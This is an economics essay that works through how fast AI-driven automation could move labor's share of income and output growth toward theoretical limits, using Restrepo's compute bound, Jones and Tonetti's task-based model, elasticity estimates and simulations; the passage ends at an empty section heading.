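Economists have calculated such adjustment times since the 1960s. Gallo (2022), in *When is the long run?*, credits the approach to papers by Sato in 1963 and 1966 and by Atkinson in 1969. Economists give a model realistic parameters, disturb it, and compute its path year by year to see how long it takes to settle. The speed is also a prediction, so they can use it to test the model.

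How fast an economy converges can depend heavily on a parameter that has no effect on whether it converges. In a version of the standard textbook model, suppose labor's share of income is two thirds, effective labor grows by 3% a year and 5% of capital wears out each year. After a disturbance, half the gap to the limit closes in 13 years and nine tenths of it in 43. If capital never wore out, this would take 35 and 115 years, nearly three times as long.

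Gallo studied two models in which demand rather than saving drives growth. He set the parameters from US data and raised the growth rate of the part of demand that does not depend on current income, such as government spending, from 2.5% to 3.5% a year. He concluded that adjustment generally takes longer than any economically meaningful span of time, and that economists should pay more attention to what their models predict along the way. In the first model, firms overshoot and then correct. A linear approximation with his parameters gives swings that take about 16 years to halve and 54 years to shrink to a tenth. Neither model contains automation, so these figures don't carry over to the labor share, but they show that more than one school of growth theory predicts slow convergence.

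### When capital and labor are substitutes

So far σ has been below one. Some writers expect AI to make capital a substitute for labor in the economy as a whole, in which case a growing supply of capital would raise capital's share towards 100%. To find out how fast, hold fixed the set of tasks that machines do. Let effective capital and effective labor be the amounts of each multiplied by their productivity. Under competition, Jones and Tonetti show that the ratio of the two income shares is then

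capital share / labor share = (effective capital / effective labor)^((σ−1)/σ)

Here σ also measures how easily capital as a whole replaces labor as a whole. At σ = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so the ratio rises by 0.2% for each 1% by which effective capital outgrows effective labor.

For capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 90%, the ratio of capital's share to labor's has to rise from 0.67 to 9, or 13.5-fold. With an exponent of 0.2, effective capital must grow about 450,000-fold relative to effective labor. That takes about 650 years if effective capital grows 2% a year faster than effective labor, and about 43 years if it grows 30% a year faster.

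A higher elasticity shortens the wait. At σ = 2 the exponent is 0.5, and the same change takes 260 years if capital grows 2% a year faster than labor and 17 years if it grows 30% faster. The limit is the same in all four cases, because it requires only that σ be above one and that capital keep growing faster than labor. Someone who argues that capital will soon take nearly all income because AI makes it a substitute for labor therefore needs figures for both σ and capital's lead in growth. A lead of 30% a year is close to normal for computers but would be extraordinary for buildings, vehicles and machinery as a whole, which is why theorems stated in terms of computing power can give much earlier dates.

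### A date from a bound

Time appears in Restrepo's theorem only through the growth of computing power, so we need a different method. He caps the labor share at eH/(Q + eH), where eH, or "human compute", is the compute it would take to replace every worker and Q is the compute in machines.

Rough estimates exist for every part of this cap. Restrepo cites a range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for the work of a human brain, so 8 billion people supply between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. For machines he uses 10^21, from an estimate covering all the graphics chips and similar processors in existence in early 2023. The cap in that year was therefore above 99.9%, too high to rule out any outcome of interest.

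To bring the cap down to a level c, compute in machines has to reach eH(1−c)/c. If it starts at Q₀ and grows at rate g, this takes

ln[(eH/Q₀) × (1−c)/c] / g years

A cap of 50% requires machines to have as much compute as people, which is between 8,000 and 8 million times what machines had in 2023. A cap of 10% requires nine times as much.

The remaining number is the growth rate. Restrepo's figures for the world's computing capacity are 10^15 operations a second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 in 2023. Capacity therefore grew 29% a year over the first 27 years and 54% a year over the next 16. The second rate is less reliable because the 2023 estimate covers only certain kinds of chip, while the 2007 estimate covers computers in general. Doubling every two years, or 41% a year, lies between the two rates. Tripling every year is much faster than either and represents a sustained boom here.

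| Growth of compute from 2023 | Brain at 10^15: cap reaches 50% | Brain at 10^15: cap reaches 10% | Brain at 10^18: cap reaches 50% | Brain at 10^18: cap reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 2031 | 2033 | 2037 | 2039 |
| 1,000-fold in 16 years | 2044 | 2049 | 2060 | 2065 |
| Doubles every two years | 2049 | 2055 | 2069 | 2075 |
| 1,000-fold in 27 years | 2058 | 2067 | 2085 | 2094 |

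The dates run from 2031 to 2094, but some inputs affect them less than one might expect because the formula contains a logarithm. Counting only half of the 8 billion people as workers brings the dates forward by two years if compute doubles every two years, and by about eight months if it triples every year. The thousandfold uncertainty about the brain shifts the dates by 20 years in the first case and six in the second. The growth rate has a larger effect because it divides the whole expression. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their effort estimating how long computing capacity can keep growing at its present rate.

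Compute can't triple every year forever. Restrepo cites 10^54 operations a second as an estimate of what might be possible in the very long run. Machines would reach that amount within 69 years if their compute tripled every year, or in about 220 years if it doubled every two years. When he says that human compute will be meager next to what machines could have, he is comparing it with an amount that is roughly 175 to 300 years away at the growth rates seen so far.

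The brain estimates may also be too low. In the theorem, e is the compute that a machine needs to replace a worker in whichever of her tasks needs the most, and software may be less efficient than a brain. Thompson and colleagues raised the possibility that some tasks need many orders of magnitude more compute. If machines need a thousand times the upper estimate, every date in the last two columns becomes another six to 27 years later. The calculation is also right only if machines spend all their compute on replacing people, and physical work needs robots and energy as well as chips.

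Even with perfect numbers, labor's share would not fall to 50% or 10% on these dates, because the cap binds only once machines have automated all bottleneck work. Until then, some people do essential work that no computer can do at any price, and they can earn far more than the cost of the compute that later replaces them. A forecast therefore also needs the date when software can do the last of this work. The labor share comes under the cap only after the later of the two dates.

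Suppose the software for the last bottleneck arrives in 2060. If compute has tripled every year, machines have so much by then that the cap on labor's share is practically zero, and the share collapses as soon as the software works. The Baumol effect could even have been raising it until that point. If compute has instead doubled every two years, the cap in 2060 is about 2% with the low estimate of the brain's compute and 96% with the high one. With the high estimate, AGI would at first hardly constrain labor's share, which would then fall over the following decades as compute grew.

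Once the cap starts to matter, the labor share falls fast. It drops from 50% to 10% in two years if compute triples yearly, and in a little over six if compute doubles every two years. A forecaster who waited for that decline would get little warning. The amount of compute and the list of essential tasks that computers still can't do would both give more.

### A ceiling that needs no date

Sometimes a limit is useful to a forecaster because nothing can exceed it on the way there. Jones and Tonetti's formula is of this kind: infinite productivity in tasks that take a fraction s of today's spending multiplies output by

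(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The factor above follows from the task model, in which each task adds a term Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) to a sum. Under competition, a task's share of spending equals its share of that sum. When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so a task in unlimited supply adds nothing. If tasks with a spending share of s become unlimited, the sum shrinks to 1−s of its former size. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), which is also negative, so output rises by a factor of (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

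The gain from free software is 0.9% at σ = 0.3, 2% at σ = 0.5 and 6.2% at σ = 0.75. When s is as small as software's 2%, the gain is close to s times σ/(1−σ). For cognitive work, with s at one third, the gains at the same values of σ are 19%, 50% and 238%.

The formula for infinite productivity also works for finite improvements if we replace 1−s with 1 − s + s·m^((σ−1)/σ), where m is the factor by which productivity rises. The table gives the gain in output when all cognitive tasks become m times as productive.

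| Productivity of cognitive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| 10 times | 19% | 43% | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 19% | 50% | 192% |
| Infinite | 19% | 50% | 238% |

At σ = 0.3, doubling productivity delivers three quarters of what infinite productivity could, so the limit is a good guide to what happens after ordinary progress. At σ = 0.75, even a thousandfold improvement leaves output well below the limit, which therefore describes a distant state.

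Reading down from the top row also shows that the choice of σ hardly matters for small improvements but matters enormously for large ones. People who disagree about σ should roughly agree on how AI affects output while it only doubles the productivity of office work, but their predictions of the end point will differ by more than a factor of ten. They therefore won't be able to tell from early output data who is right.

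To convert a ceiling into a growth rate, we have to choose a period over which the gain occurs. At σ = 0.3, a gain of 19% spread over ten years adds 1.7 percentage points to yearly growth, and spread over 50 years it adds about a third of a point. An economy growing by 2% a year gains 19% in about nine years. So someone who forecasts that AI will add five points a year for a decade by automating cognitive work has to assume a higher σ, a larger s, or a change outside the formula.

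Jones and Tonetti state that their calculation assumes "no other changes", which leaves the people who used to do the automated work with nothing to do. Suppose labor receives two thirds of income, half of it for cognitive work. If everyone whose cognitive work is automated moves to the remaining human tasks and does them as well as the people already there, the number of workers on those tasks doubles. With σ at 0.3 and the same stock of machines, output then rises by 48% instead of 19%. The 19% is a ceiling only if nothing else changes, and over 50 years people would surely move to other work, although many would be worse at it than this example assumes.

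In that case, labor's share of income falls from two thirds to about 17%, because twice as many people now compete to work alongside the same machines. If the displaced workers had stayed idle, those still employed would have received half of all income. The formula leaves out new investment, which would reverse part of the fall. A low ceiling on output therefore doesn't mean wages are safe, since a change that raises output by less than half can still cut labor's share by three quarters.

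The ceiling also depends on which tasks count as automated. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of the tasks and can never do the other 5%. Output then rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3, 20 at σ = 0.5 and 8,000 at σ = 0.75. A 3.6-fold rise equals about 64 years of growth at 2% a year. After that gain, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the last 5%.

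## Choosing the numbers

To estimate how fast an economy would approach the limit in any of these theorems, a forecaster needs σ, the automation rate θ, and the rate at which machines improve at the tasks they already do. Economists infer all three from wages, income shares and productivity statistics rather than measuring them directly, and each inference adds its own assumption.

### Two different elasticities

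In the task model, σ measures how easily one task can replace another. But most published estimates are of the capital-labor elasticity, which measures how much firms shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. If that elasticity is 0.5, a 10% rise in relative wages leads firms to use about 5% more capital per worker.

When labor becomes more expensive, a firm can buy less of the tasks that people do, to an extent that depends on σ. It can also give some of those tasks to machines. Over a year or two, most firms keep the same division of tasks, so their response mainly reflects σ. Over decades they also automate, which makes the response larger. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the capital-labor elasticity as an upper bound on σ.

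In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the capital-labor elasticity from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close to the value of one that most textbook models assume. They argue that this average is far too high, mainly because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor statistically significant results.

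An estimate usually counts as significant if it is at least twice its standard error, which measures how imprecise it is. An elasticity of 0.2 is therefore significant if the standard error is 0.1, but with a standard error of 0.4 the estimate must be at least 0.8. If researchers keep adjusting their methods until the result is significant, the least precise studies end up with the largest estimates. Without such selection, the size of an estimate would be unrelated to its precision. Gechert and colleagues find a strong bias of this kind, and correcting for it lowers the average estimate to 0.5.

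They get from 0.5 to 0.3 by giving more weight to studies they consider better designed. It is enough to prefer studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use information on how firms choose their capital, not only their labor. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is then 0.6. Someone who rejects both preferences should stay closer to 0.5.

Other recent estimates are a little higher. Jones and Tonetti report that Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5 for the United States, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti set σ itself to 0.3. If the capital-labor elasticity is 0.3 and is an upper bound on σ, then σ should be below 0.3, but Young's estimates would allow a higher value. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable to me.

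The best-known estimate above one comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), who attribute the worldwide fall in labor's share to cheaper investment goods. Gechert and colleagues point out that this explanation works only if the elasticity is above one, because below one cheaper capital raises labor's share. They also cite Glover and Short, who trace the high estimate to biases in the method.

The task model can reconcile the two sides. If σ is 0.3 but cheaper capital leads firms to automate more tasks, labor's share may fall. A researcher who ignores the change in tasks will then conclude that the elasticity is above one. That estimate would fairly describe how the economy responds over decades, but it would be a poor value for σ.

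### Why past estimates may not last

The distinction between the two elasticities also limits what we can learn from past data about a highly automated economy. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and capital's share of income settles near 36%, after which it no longer responds to the price of capital relative to labor. Capital's share then behaves as it would with a capital-labor elasticity of one, although σ is 0.3 throughout. If their model is right about that future, the estimates of 0.3 to 0.5 from past decades will not apply to it.

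Restrepo's model is more extreme. Once compute can replace any worker at a fixed rate, compute and labor are perfect substitutes, so the capital-labor elasticity is infinite whatever the value of σ. No regression on twentieth-century data could have detected this, because throughout that period there were many tasks that machines could not do at any price.

Estimating the elasticity is difficult even with historical data. Economists compare changes in capital per worker with changes in relative wages, but technology also changes capital per worker, so they have to make an assumption about how it does so. Gechert and colleagues find that this assumption has had little systematic effect on the estimates so far, but that finding is less reassuring for a period in which automation might speed up abruptly.

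### Dating automation with a language model

No statistical agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool in which a language model searches for sources and writes a report. It listed 100 to 150 tasks for each sector. Every task had to be essential, something that people could in principle do, and part of the work in 1950 as well as today. The model then estimated what percentage of each task was automated in one year of each decade. Jones and Tonetti averaged these percentages, counting every task equally.

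The result for private business is the θ of 1.7% a year used above. Among the five industries studied, the average rate ranges from 1.6% in retail to 4.2% in computers and electronics.

These figures have no margins of error yet, but Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to get them. The printed instructions for motor vehicles also still contain a question about what fraction of farms have automated a task, evidently left over from the agriculture version. More seriously, the list leaves out any task that did not exist in 1950. If people do most of the newer tasks, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, the measured θ is too high.

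### How fast machines improve

Given θ, Jones and Tonetti can calculate how much faster machines have improved than people. They start with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor do not explain. In private business, it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. The calculation then takes three steps.

1. Output per worker and labor's share together show how fast effective labor per worker grew: 2.3% a year.
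2. Automation accounts for some of this, because it concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.3 that effect is θ/(1−σ), or 2.4% a year. Subtracting it leaves −0.1%, which covers people getting better at their tasks plus all other sources of productivity growth.
3. TFP grew 1.3 points faster than this −0.1%. Only better machines can explain the difference, and tasks done by machines make up 35% of costs on average. Machines must therefore have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people, after allowing for rounding.

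The official statistics have already removed the contribution of education, which helps explain why the −0.1% looks low. Jones and Tonetti guess that, without a computer, a graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays.

Step 2 assumes that firms automate tasks that use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If the automated tasks used more labor than average, the true gap is larger than 3.6 points, so they present 3.6 as a lower bound. The bound is above 3 points in all six sectors they study. If firms automated tasks that used little labor, the true gap could be smaller than the bound.

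How much growth was due to automation depends on whether one counts only the switch from workers to machines or also the machines' later improvement. A firm switches a task to machines when they become as cheap as workers, so the switch itself saves nothing, and counting it alone puts automation's contribution at zero. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving while a worker would not have.

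To capture this later gain, Jones and Tonetti use the scenario in which automation stops in 1950 but machines keep improving. Capital's share of income then falls to almost nothing, so further improvement in machines affects almost none of the economy's costs. About 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The calculation assumes that engineers would have kept improving machines just as fast with no new tasks to use them on, which Jones and Tonetti doubt.

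The loss is only 28% for agriculture, where machines already received a large share of income and their improvement outpaced people's by a smaller margin. Freezing automation in 1987 instead removes 20% of later growth in computers, 50% in both retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles, partly because the effect has had less time to build up.

### How fragile the estimate is

The table shows Jones and Tonetti's lower bounds on how much faster machines improved than people, in percentage points a year, under other values of σ and with the automation rate cut in half.

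| Assumption | Private business | Agriculture | Software | Motor vehicles | Retail | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| σ = 0.3, θ halved | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Halving θ nearly removes the gap in private business. Automation then accounts for only 1.2 points of the growth in effective labor, which leaves 1.1% a year for people and other sources. That is almost all of TFP growth, so little is left to attribute to machines. An error of 0.1 points in θ shifts the estimated gap by about 0.4 points, because the calculation divides θ by 1−σ and then by capital's share of costs.

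The 87% is just as sensitive to σ. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, where productivity would have declined without further automation. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the halved rate.

The central numbers have also changed between drafts. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, puts the gap at 5% a year, the automation rate at 2% and the contribution of automation at "around half" of growth. Jones and Tonetti's abstract from that month also gave a gap of at least 5 points, though it counted other productivity growth on the human side. The March draft puts the gap at 3 points, and its first page includes a warning that the numbers may change.

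### What the numbers imply together

For labor's share, errors in these numbers partly cancel, provided that they all come from the same calculation. To see why, suppose that machines improve at a rate M and that the return on capital stays constant. The tasks that machines do then get cheaper at the rate M, and spending on them shrinks by (1−σ)M a year. Workers gain what capital loses. Meanwhile they lose a fraction θ of their own share as tasks pass to machines. If X is labor's share, it changes each year by

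(1−σ)M(1−X) − θX

The two flows balance when X equals (1−σ)M / ((1−σ)M + θ). With σ = 0.3, θ = 1.7% and M = 3.5% (the gap of 3.6 points less the 0.1% decline on the human side), labor's share settles at 59%. If Jones and Tonetti's historical rates continue, labor's share will barely move, falling from 60% to about 59% after 50 years. The earlier example with the same σ and θ gave 52% because it held wage growth at 2% a year. Here better machines raise wages by 2.3% a year relative to people's productivity, which offsets nearly all of the automation.

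In Aghion and colleagues' equations, labor's share would instead rise towards 100% if machines kept improving. Machines in these equations are equally good at every task they can do, so a task becomes cheap as soon as it is automated and adds little to capital's income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a newly automated task initially costs as much as it did with workers.

Changing only σ, to 0.5, lowers labor's share after 50 years to 52%. But M = 3.5% no longer fits the historical record when σ = 0.5. By Jones and Tonetti's calculation, machines must then have improved by 5.3% a year, which puts labor's share at 61%. Choosing parameters so that a model reproduces measured facts is called calibration. After recalibration, varying σ from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the forecast by only three percentage points.

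If θ is halved, labor's share rises to 72% with M unchanged but falls to 54% with M recalibrated to 1.2% a year. A forecaster who takes σ, θ and machine productivity from three different papers can easily get the direction of change wrong.

Recalibration matters less if AI breaks with the past, because the numbers no longer have to jointly fit the historical record. If the whole economy automates at the computer sector's rate of 4.2% a year but machines improve only at their old pace, labor's share after 50 years is 38%. If machines also improve as fast as they did in the computer sector (9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, who improve by 0.5% a year), labor's share is 62%. The second result is less certain, because such rapid progress would probably raise the return on capital, which would slow the fall in the price of automated tasks and shift income away from workers.

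Forecasters disagree mainly about such breaks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes the difference to earlier automation. More precise estimates of θ since 1950 would not settle that dispute.

### Estimates for the next ten years

Some economists estimate what AI will add to productivity over a decade without using long historical accounts. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu (2024) estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Aghion and Bunel (2024) dispute some of his empirical choices and estimate 0.7 points. Over ten years, the total gain would be less than 1% on the first estimate and about 7% on the second.

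Either number is consistent with a rise or a fall in labor's share. If the additional 0.7 points came entirely from better machines at tasks that are already automated, labor's share would rise from 60% to about 63% in ten years, because those tasks would take up less spending. For the share to stay at 60%, θ would have to rise to about 2.5% a year, and if θ rose further, the share would fall. The same reasoning applies to Acemoglu's estimate, but the effects are too small to detect in the data.

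A boost that lasts only ten years also has little effect later. In the equation above, half of any gap between labor's share and its long-run level closes in about 17 years, so the additional three points shrink to less than one by year 50.

### Is automation slow enough for a stable share?

Bond and Kremens conclude from a rough calibration that US automation is below the threshold at which capital takes all income. We can check this with Jones and Tonetti's numbers. The threshold for θ is (1−σ)(A_K − δ − ρ). The hard term to estimate is A_K, the output per unit of capital if machines did everything.

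Current returns to capital set a lower bound on A_K. Jones and Tonetti assume the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, and capital receives 42% of income, so a unit of capital earns about 17% a year before depreciation. That return cannot exceed A_K, so A_K must be at least about 17%. With Jones and Tonetti's δ of 5% and an assumed ρ of 4%, the threshold is at least 5.5% a year at σ = 0.3 and 3.9% at σ = 0.5. The measured rate of 1.7% is far below both. The computer sector's 4.2% would pass the threshold at σ = 0.5 but not at σ = 0.3.

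The conclusion is less secure if people cannot cut their hours. With η = 0.3, as in the earlier example, the lower bound on the threshold at σ = 0.3 falls to 1.6%, just under the measured rate. But the actual threshold is probably far above this bound. If machines already do 81% of the tasks and receive only 42% of income, the task model implies that A_K is about 43% rather than 17%. The threshold is then 24% with flexible hours and 7% with fixed hours.

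On these figures, I would side with Bond and Kremens about the present. Their case could be weaker than it looks, because part of what statisticians record as capital income may be monopoly profit, in which case capital earns less than 17%, and because the 81% comes from the same language model as θ. On the other hand, Bond and Kremens hold A_K constant. If machines keep improving, the threshold rises and capital dominance becomes harder to reach.

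### The numbers side by side

The table starts from a labor share of 60% and uses the equation for X above. With σ = 0.3, θ = 1.7% and M = 3.5%, the share after 50 years is 59%. The fourth column changes one number and keeps the others at these values. The last column takes the other numbers from the same calculation as the changed one.

| Parameter | Range | Source | Labor share after 50 years, one number changed | Labor share after 50 years, numbers matched |
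|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | 0.1 to 0.5 | Jones and Tonetti's robustness checks | 65% to 52% | 58% to 61% |
| σ, if equal to the capital-labor elasticity | 0.3 to 0.6 | Gechert and colleagues: best guess and upper bound | 59% to 48% | 59% to 61% |
| θ, if the language model overstates it | 0.85% to 1.7% | Jones and Tonetti: halved and measured rates | 72% to 59% | 54% to 59% |
| θ, if automation speeds up | 1.7% to 4.2% | Jones and Tonetti: private business and computers | 59% to 38% | 59% to 62% |
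| M, improvement of machines | 2.6% to 5.3% | Jones and Tonetti, at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 | 53% to 68% | 58% to 61% |
| AI's addition to TFP growth for ten years, through better machines only | under 0.1 to 0.7 points | Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel | 59% to 60% | not available |

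## Simulating the path from today

A simulation of an economy starts from its present state and repeatedly applies equations, which economists call laws of motion, for how each quantity changes over a year. For example, labor's share, X, changes by (1−σ)M(1−X) − θX each year. At σ = 0.3, θ = 1.7% and M = 3.5%, a labor share of 60% gains 0.98 points from better machines and loses 1.02 points to automation over a year, which leaves it at 59.96%. Fifty such steps give the 59% found earlier.

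That equation takes θ and M as given. A full simulation also has to explain them, because both depend on how much people invest and discover along the way. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a law of motion for everything that carries over from one year to the next, such as capital, knowledge and the workforce.
2. Choose starting values and parameters that reproduce today's economy and, if possible, several past dates.
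3. Run the model forward.
4. Change the premise that decides the limit, leave everything else alone, and run it again.
5. Find the year in which the runs part. Until then, the forecast does not depend on that premise.

### A model in which automation speeds up research

In the March 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, all knowledge is a single stock of ideas, Q. Each year the economy puts 20% of output into new capital and another fixed fraction, R, into research, which adds to the stock:

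change in Q = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Here q is a constant, λ is 1 and φ is −2. The negative φ means ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. With these values, Q grows at the rate qR/Q³, so each time Q doubles, keeping its growth rate the same takes eight times as much research.

New ideas help machines more than people. A 1% increase in Q makes machines 4.13% better at the tasks they can do, and people 0.5% better. Q grows by 1% a year at the start, so machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did historically. Firms automate tasks as machines become cheaper than workers, so the model determines the automation rate instead of taking it as an input. Better machines lead to more automation, which raises output, and the extra output pays for research that improves machines further.

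Jones and Tonetti estimate how machines' ability varies from task to task by fitting the model to capital's share and the fraction of tasks automated in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. They can't infer from history how good machines will be at tasks that no machine has yet done, so they try three assumptions.

| Assumption about the last tasks | Capital share in the limit | Growth of income per person in the limit |
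|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of the tasks | 0% | 0.5% a year |
| People's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | about 36% | 19% a year |
| Machines do every task from some finite date | 100% | explosive |

In the first case, the Baumol effect reduces capital's share to zero even though machines do 97% of the tasks, and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

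The three income paths stay together for about 75 years because the assumptions concern only the hardest tasks, which start to matter once automation gets near them. People did 19% of the tasks in 2023. If that share falls by 1.7% a year, it takes 109 years to reach 3%, or somewhat less if automation speeds up. A forecaster can estimate when the paths will diverge before running any simulation. If people do a fraction 1−α of the tasks today and the disputed assumption concerns the last fraction ε, the paths diverge after roughly ln((1−α)/ε)/θ years, where θ is the annual automation rate. At the computer sector's rate of 4.2%, that is 44 years.

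Growth in these runs rises only from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075. Jones and Tonetti report that income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The 13% probably belongs to 2075 instead, because if growth rises smoothly to 2.5% in that year, income is only 6% or 7% higher in 2060 and 13% higher around 2075. With either date, the effect over the next few decades is small.

Some of the acceleration does not come from AI. In the calibration, productivity from sources other than better machines and better workers initially falls by 0.6% a year, and Jones and Tonetti assume that this decline fades away. Once it has, growth is at least 0.6 percentage points higher, which is more than the whole increase through 2075. At first, the feedback through research does not speed up growth, because total output and research spending both grow by 3% a year, including 1% from population growth,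 and this is exactly the increase in spending needed to keep ideas growing at 1% a year.

### Why the limit is fragile

The 19% in the table comes from an index of increasing returns, Φ, which measures how much additional output results when 1% more output goes once around the loop. In the long run, 1% more research yields a third of a percent more ideas. The stock of ideas in turn affects output per person through both people and machines:

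- People contribute 0.5% for each 1% increase in ideas.
- Machines contribute 4.13% times the ratio of capital's share of income to labor's. That ratio is 0.57 in the limit, so their contribution is 2.36%. It includes the effect of the additional capital that higher output pays for.

Adding these gives 2.86%, and a third of that is 0.95%, so Φ is 0.95. Writing b_L for the 0.5, b_K for the 4.13 and s for capital's share in the limit, the general formula is

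Φ = [λ/(1−φ)] × [b_L + b_K × s/(1−s)]

If income per person grows at a rate g and population at n, total output grows at g + n. Going around the loop once turns this into growth of income per person at Φ(g + n). On a balanced growth path that has to equal g, so

g = Φn/(1−Φ)

With population growth of 1% a year, this gives the following rates.

| Φ | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|
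| 0.80 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 49% |
| 1 or more | explosive |

Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to choose a row. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ is roughly the growth of people's own productivity plus θ/(1−σ), divided by the growth of total output. For private business this is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or 0.98. Lowering θ by a tenth would make Φ 0.90, and raising it by a tenth would make Φ 1.06. The estimate of θ came from a language model, and an error of a tenth in it is enough to turn 9% growth into an explosion. Population growth matters just as much, because without it long-run growth would be zero for every Φ below one.

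The parameter list probably contains a misprint that would affect anyone rebuilding the model. In the limit, capital's share is 1/(µ(1−σ)), where µ describes how quickly machines' ability falls off towards the hardest tasks. The printed µ of 3.46 would give a capital share of 41%, a Φ of 1.13 and an explosion. The reported capital share of 36% and Φ of 0.95 require a µ of 3.93, which is the printed value of the next parameter in the list, so the two values were probably swapped.

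The limit has already changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and a gap of 5 points between machines and people. Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded even if people's share of the tasks never quite reached zero. In the draft from two months later, the same assumption led to steady growth. But even in the January draft, with its explosive limit, income in 2060 was only 19% above trend.

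The speed of research affects those decades much more than the last tasks do. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti also tried a one-time, permanent 25% increase in research productivity. After 20 years, income was 22% above trend instead of 4%.

### If all machines improved like computers

In the second calibration, machines everywhere improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer sector. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the date only marks where the equations stop being usable.

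These numbers are also still changing. In slides Jones presented in May 2026, growth in 2040 is 13%, up from 9.6% in the March draft, and income that year is 3.2 times its trend, up from 2.4 times. The results for the calibration based on private business changed much less, with the income gain rising from 13% to 15%.

Φ is 2.06 in the March version of this calibration. For Φ above one, Jones and Tonetti give a quick estimate of the time until the explosion, 1/((Φ−1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. The estimate is 22 years, but in the full simulation the explosion takes almost 40 because the tasks that people still do hold output back. The estimate is useful for an order of magnitude, but its date is too early.

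The run also starts from a growth rate that the United States did not have. Income per person has stayed near its 2% trend since 2020, so a forecaster who expects a break from that trend has to shift the whole path to a later starting date.

### Does fast automation start too late?

Some critics object that even this calibration automates work too slowly. They argue that AI has begun to learn generally instead of one task at a time, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show it. If general-purpose robots can match people at physical work by about 2030, few essential tasks will be left for people. Human labor would then no longer be a bottleneck for total output, though other things, such as energy, still could be.

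To put this view into the model, suppose that machines can do everything from 2030 and that a unit of capital then produces 0.43 units of output a year, the estimate of A_K derived earlier from Jones and Tonetti's data. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital grows by 3.6% a year. Output grows at that rate plus the rate at which machines improve.

| Improvement of machines per year | Output growth in 2030 | Output growth in 2040 |
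|---|---|---|
| 3.5%, as in private business | 7% | 11% |
| 10%, as in computers | 14% | 28% |

A forecast of about 30% growth by 2040 is therefore consistent with the model, provided that machines can do all work by 2030 and then improve as fast as computers have. The calculation does not use the elasticity σ, so disagreement about the 30% should focus on how soon robots will arrive and how fast they will improve.

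For people's share of the tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 3% in 2030, machines would have to take over 26% of the remaining tasks every year, about 15 times the historical rate for private business and six times the rate for computers. I wouldn't rule this out on the historical record alone, since the critics argue that the record no longer applies, but they need direct evidence that the rate has jumped.

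Other objections concern the structure of the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that firms have strong incentives to aim innovation at bottlenecks, whereas in the model a single stock of ideas improves everything in fixed proportions. Innovation aimed at bottlenecks would matter early, because it would help with the tasks that hold back output today. Because it has only a single stock of ideas, the model also cannot represent AI research that mainly speeds up further AI research.

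Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" whose number grows with investment. Machines in the model already replace workers perfectly in any task they can do, so digital workers would change the results only if they could do more tasks than other machines or multiply faster. AI could also raise λ and φ by helping scientists search and combine earlier work. Because Φ is close to one, either raising φ from −2 to −1.85 or raising λ from 1 to 1.06 would be enough for an explosion. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are much harder to build than to suggest.

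A slow rise in income also doesn't mean that harms will come slowly. Jones notes that damage to a single essential link, such as the financial system, can be very costly, and the simulations don't include such damage.

### Bounded and unbounded tasks

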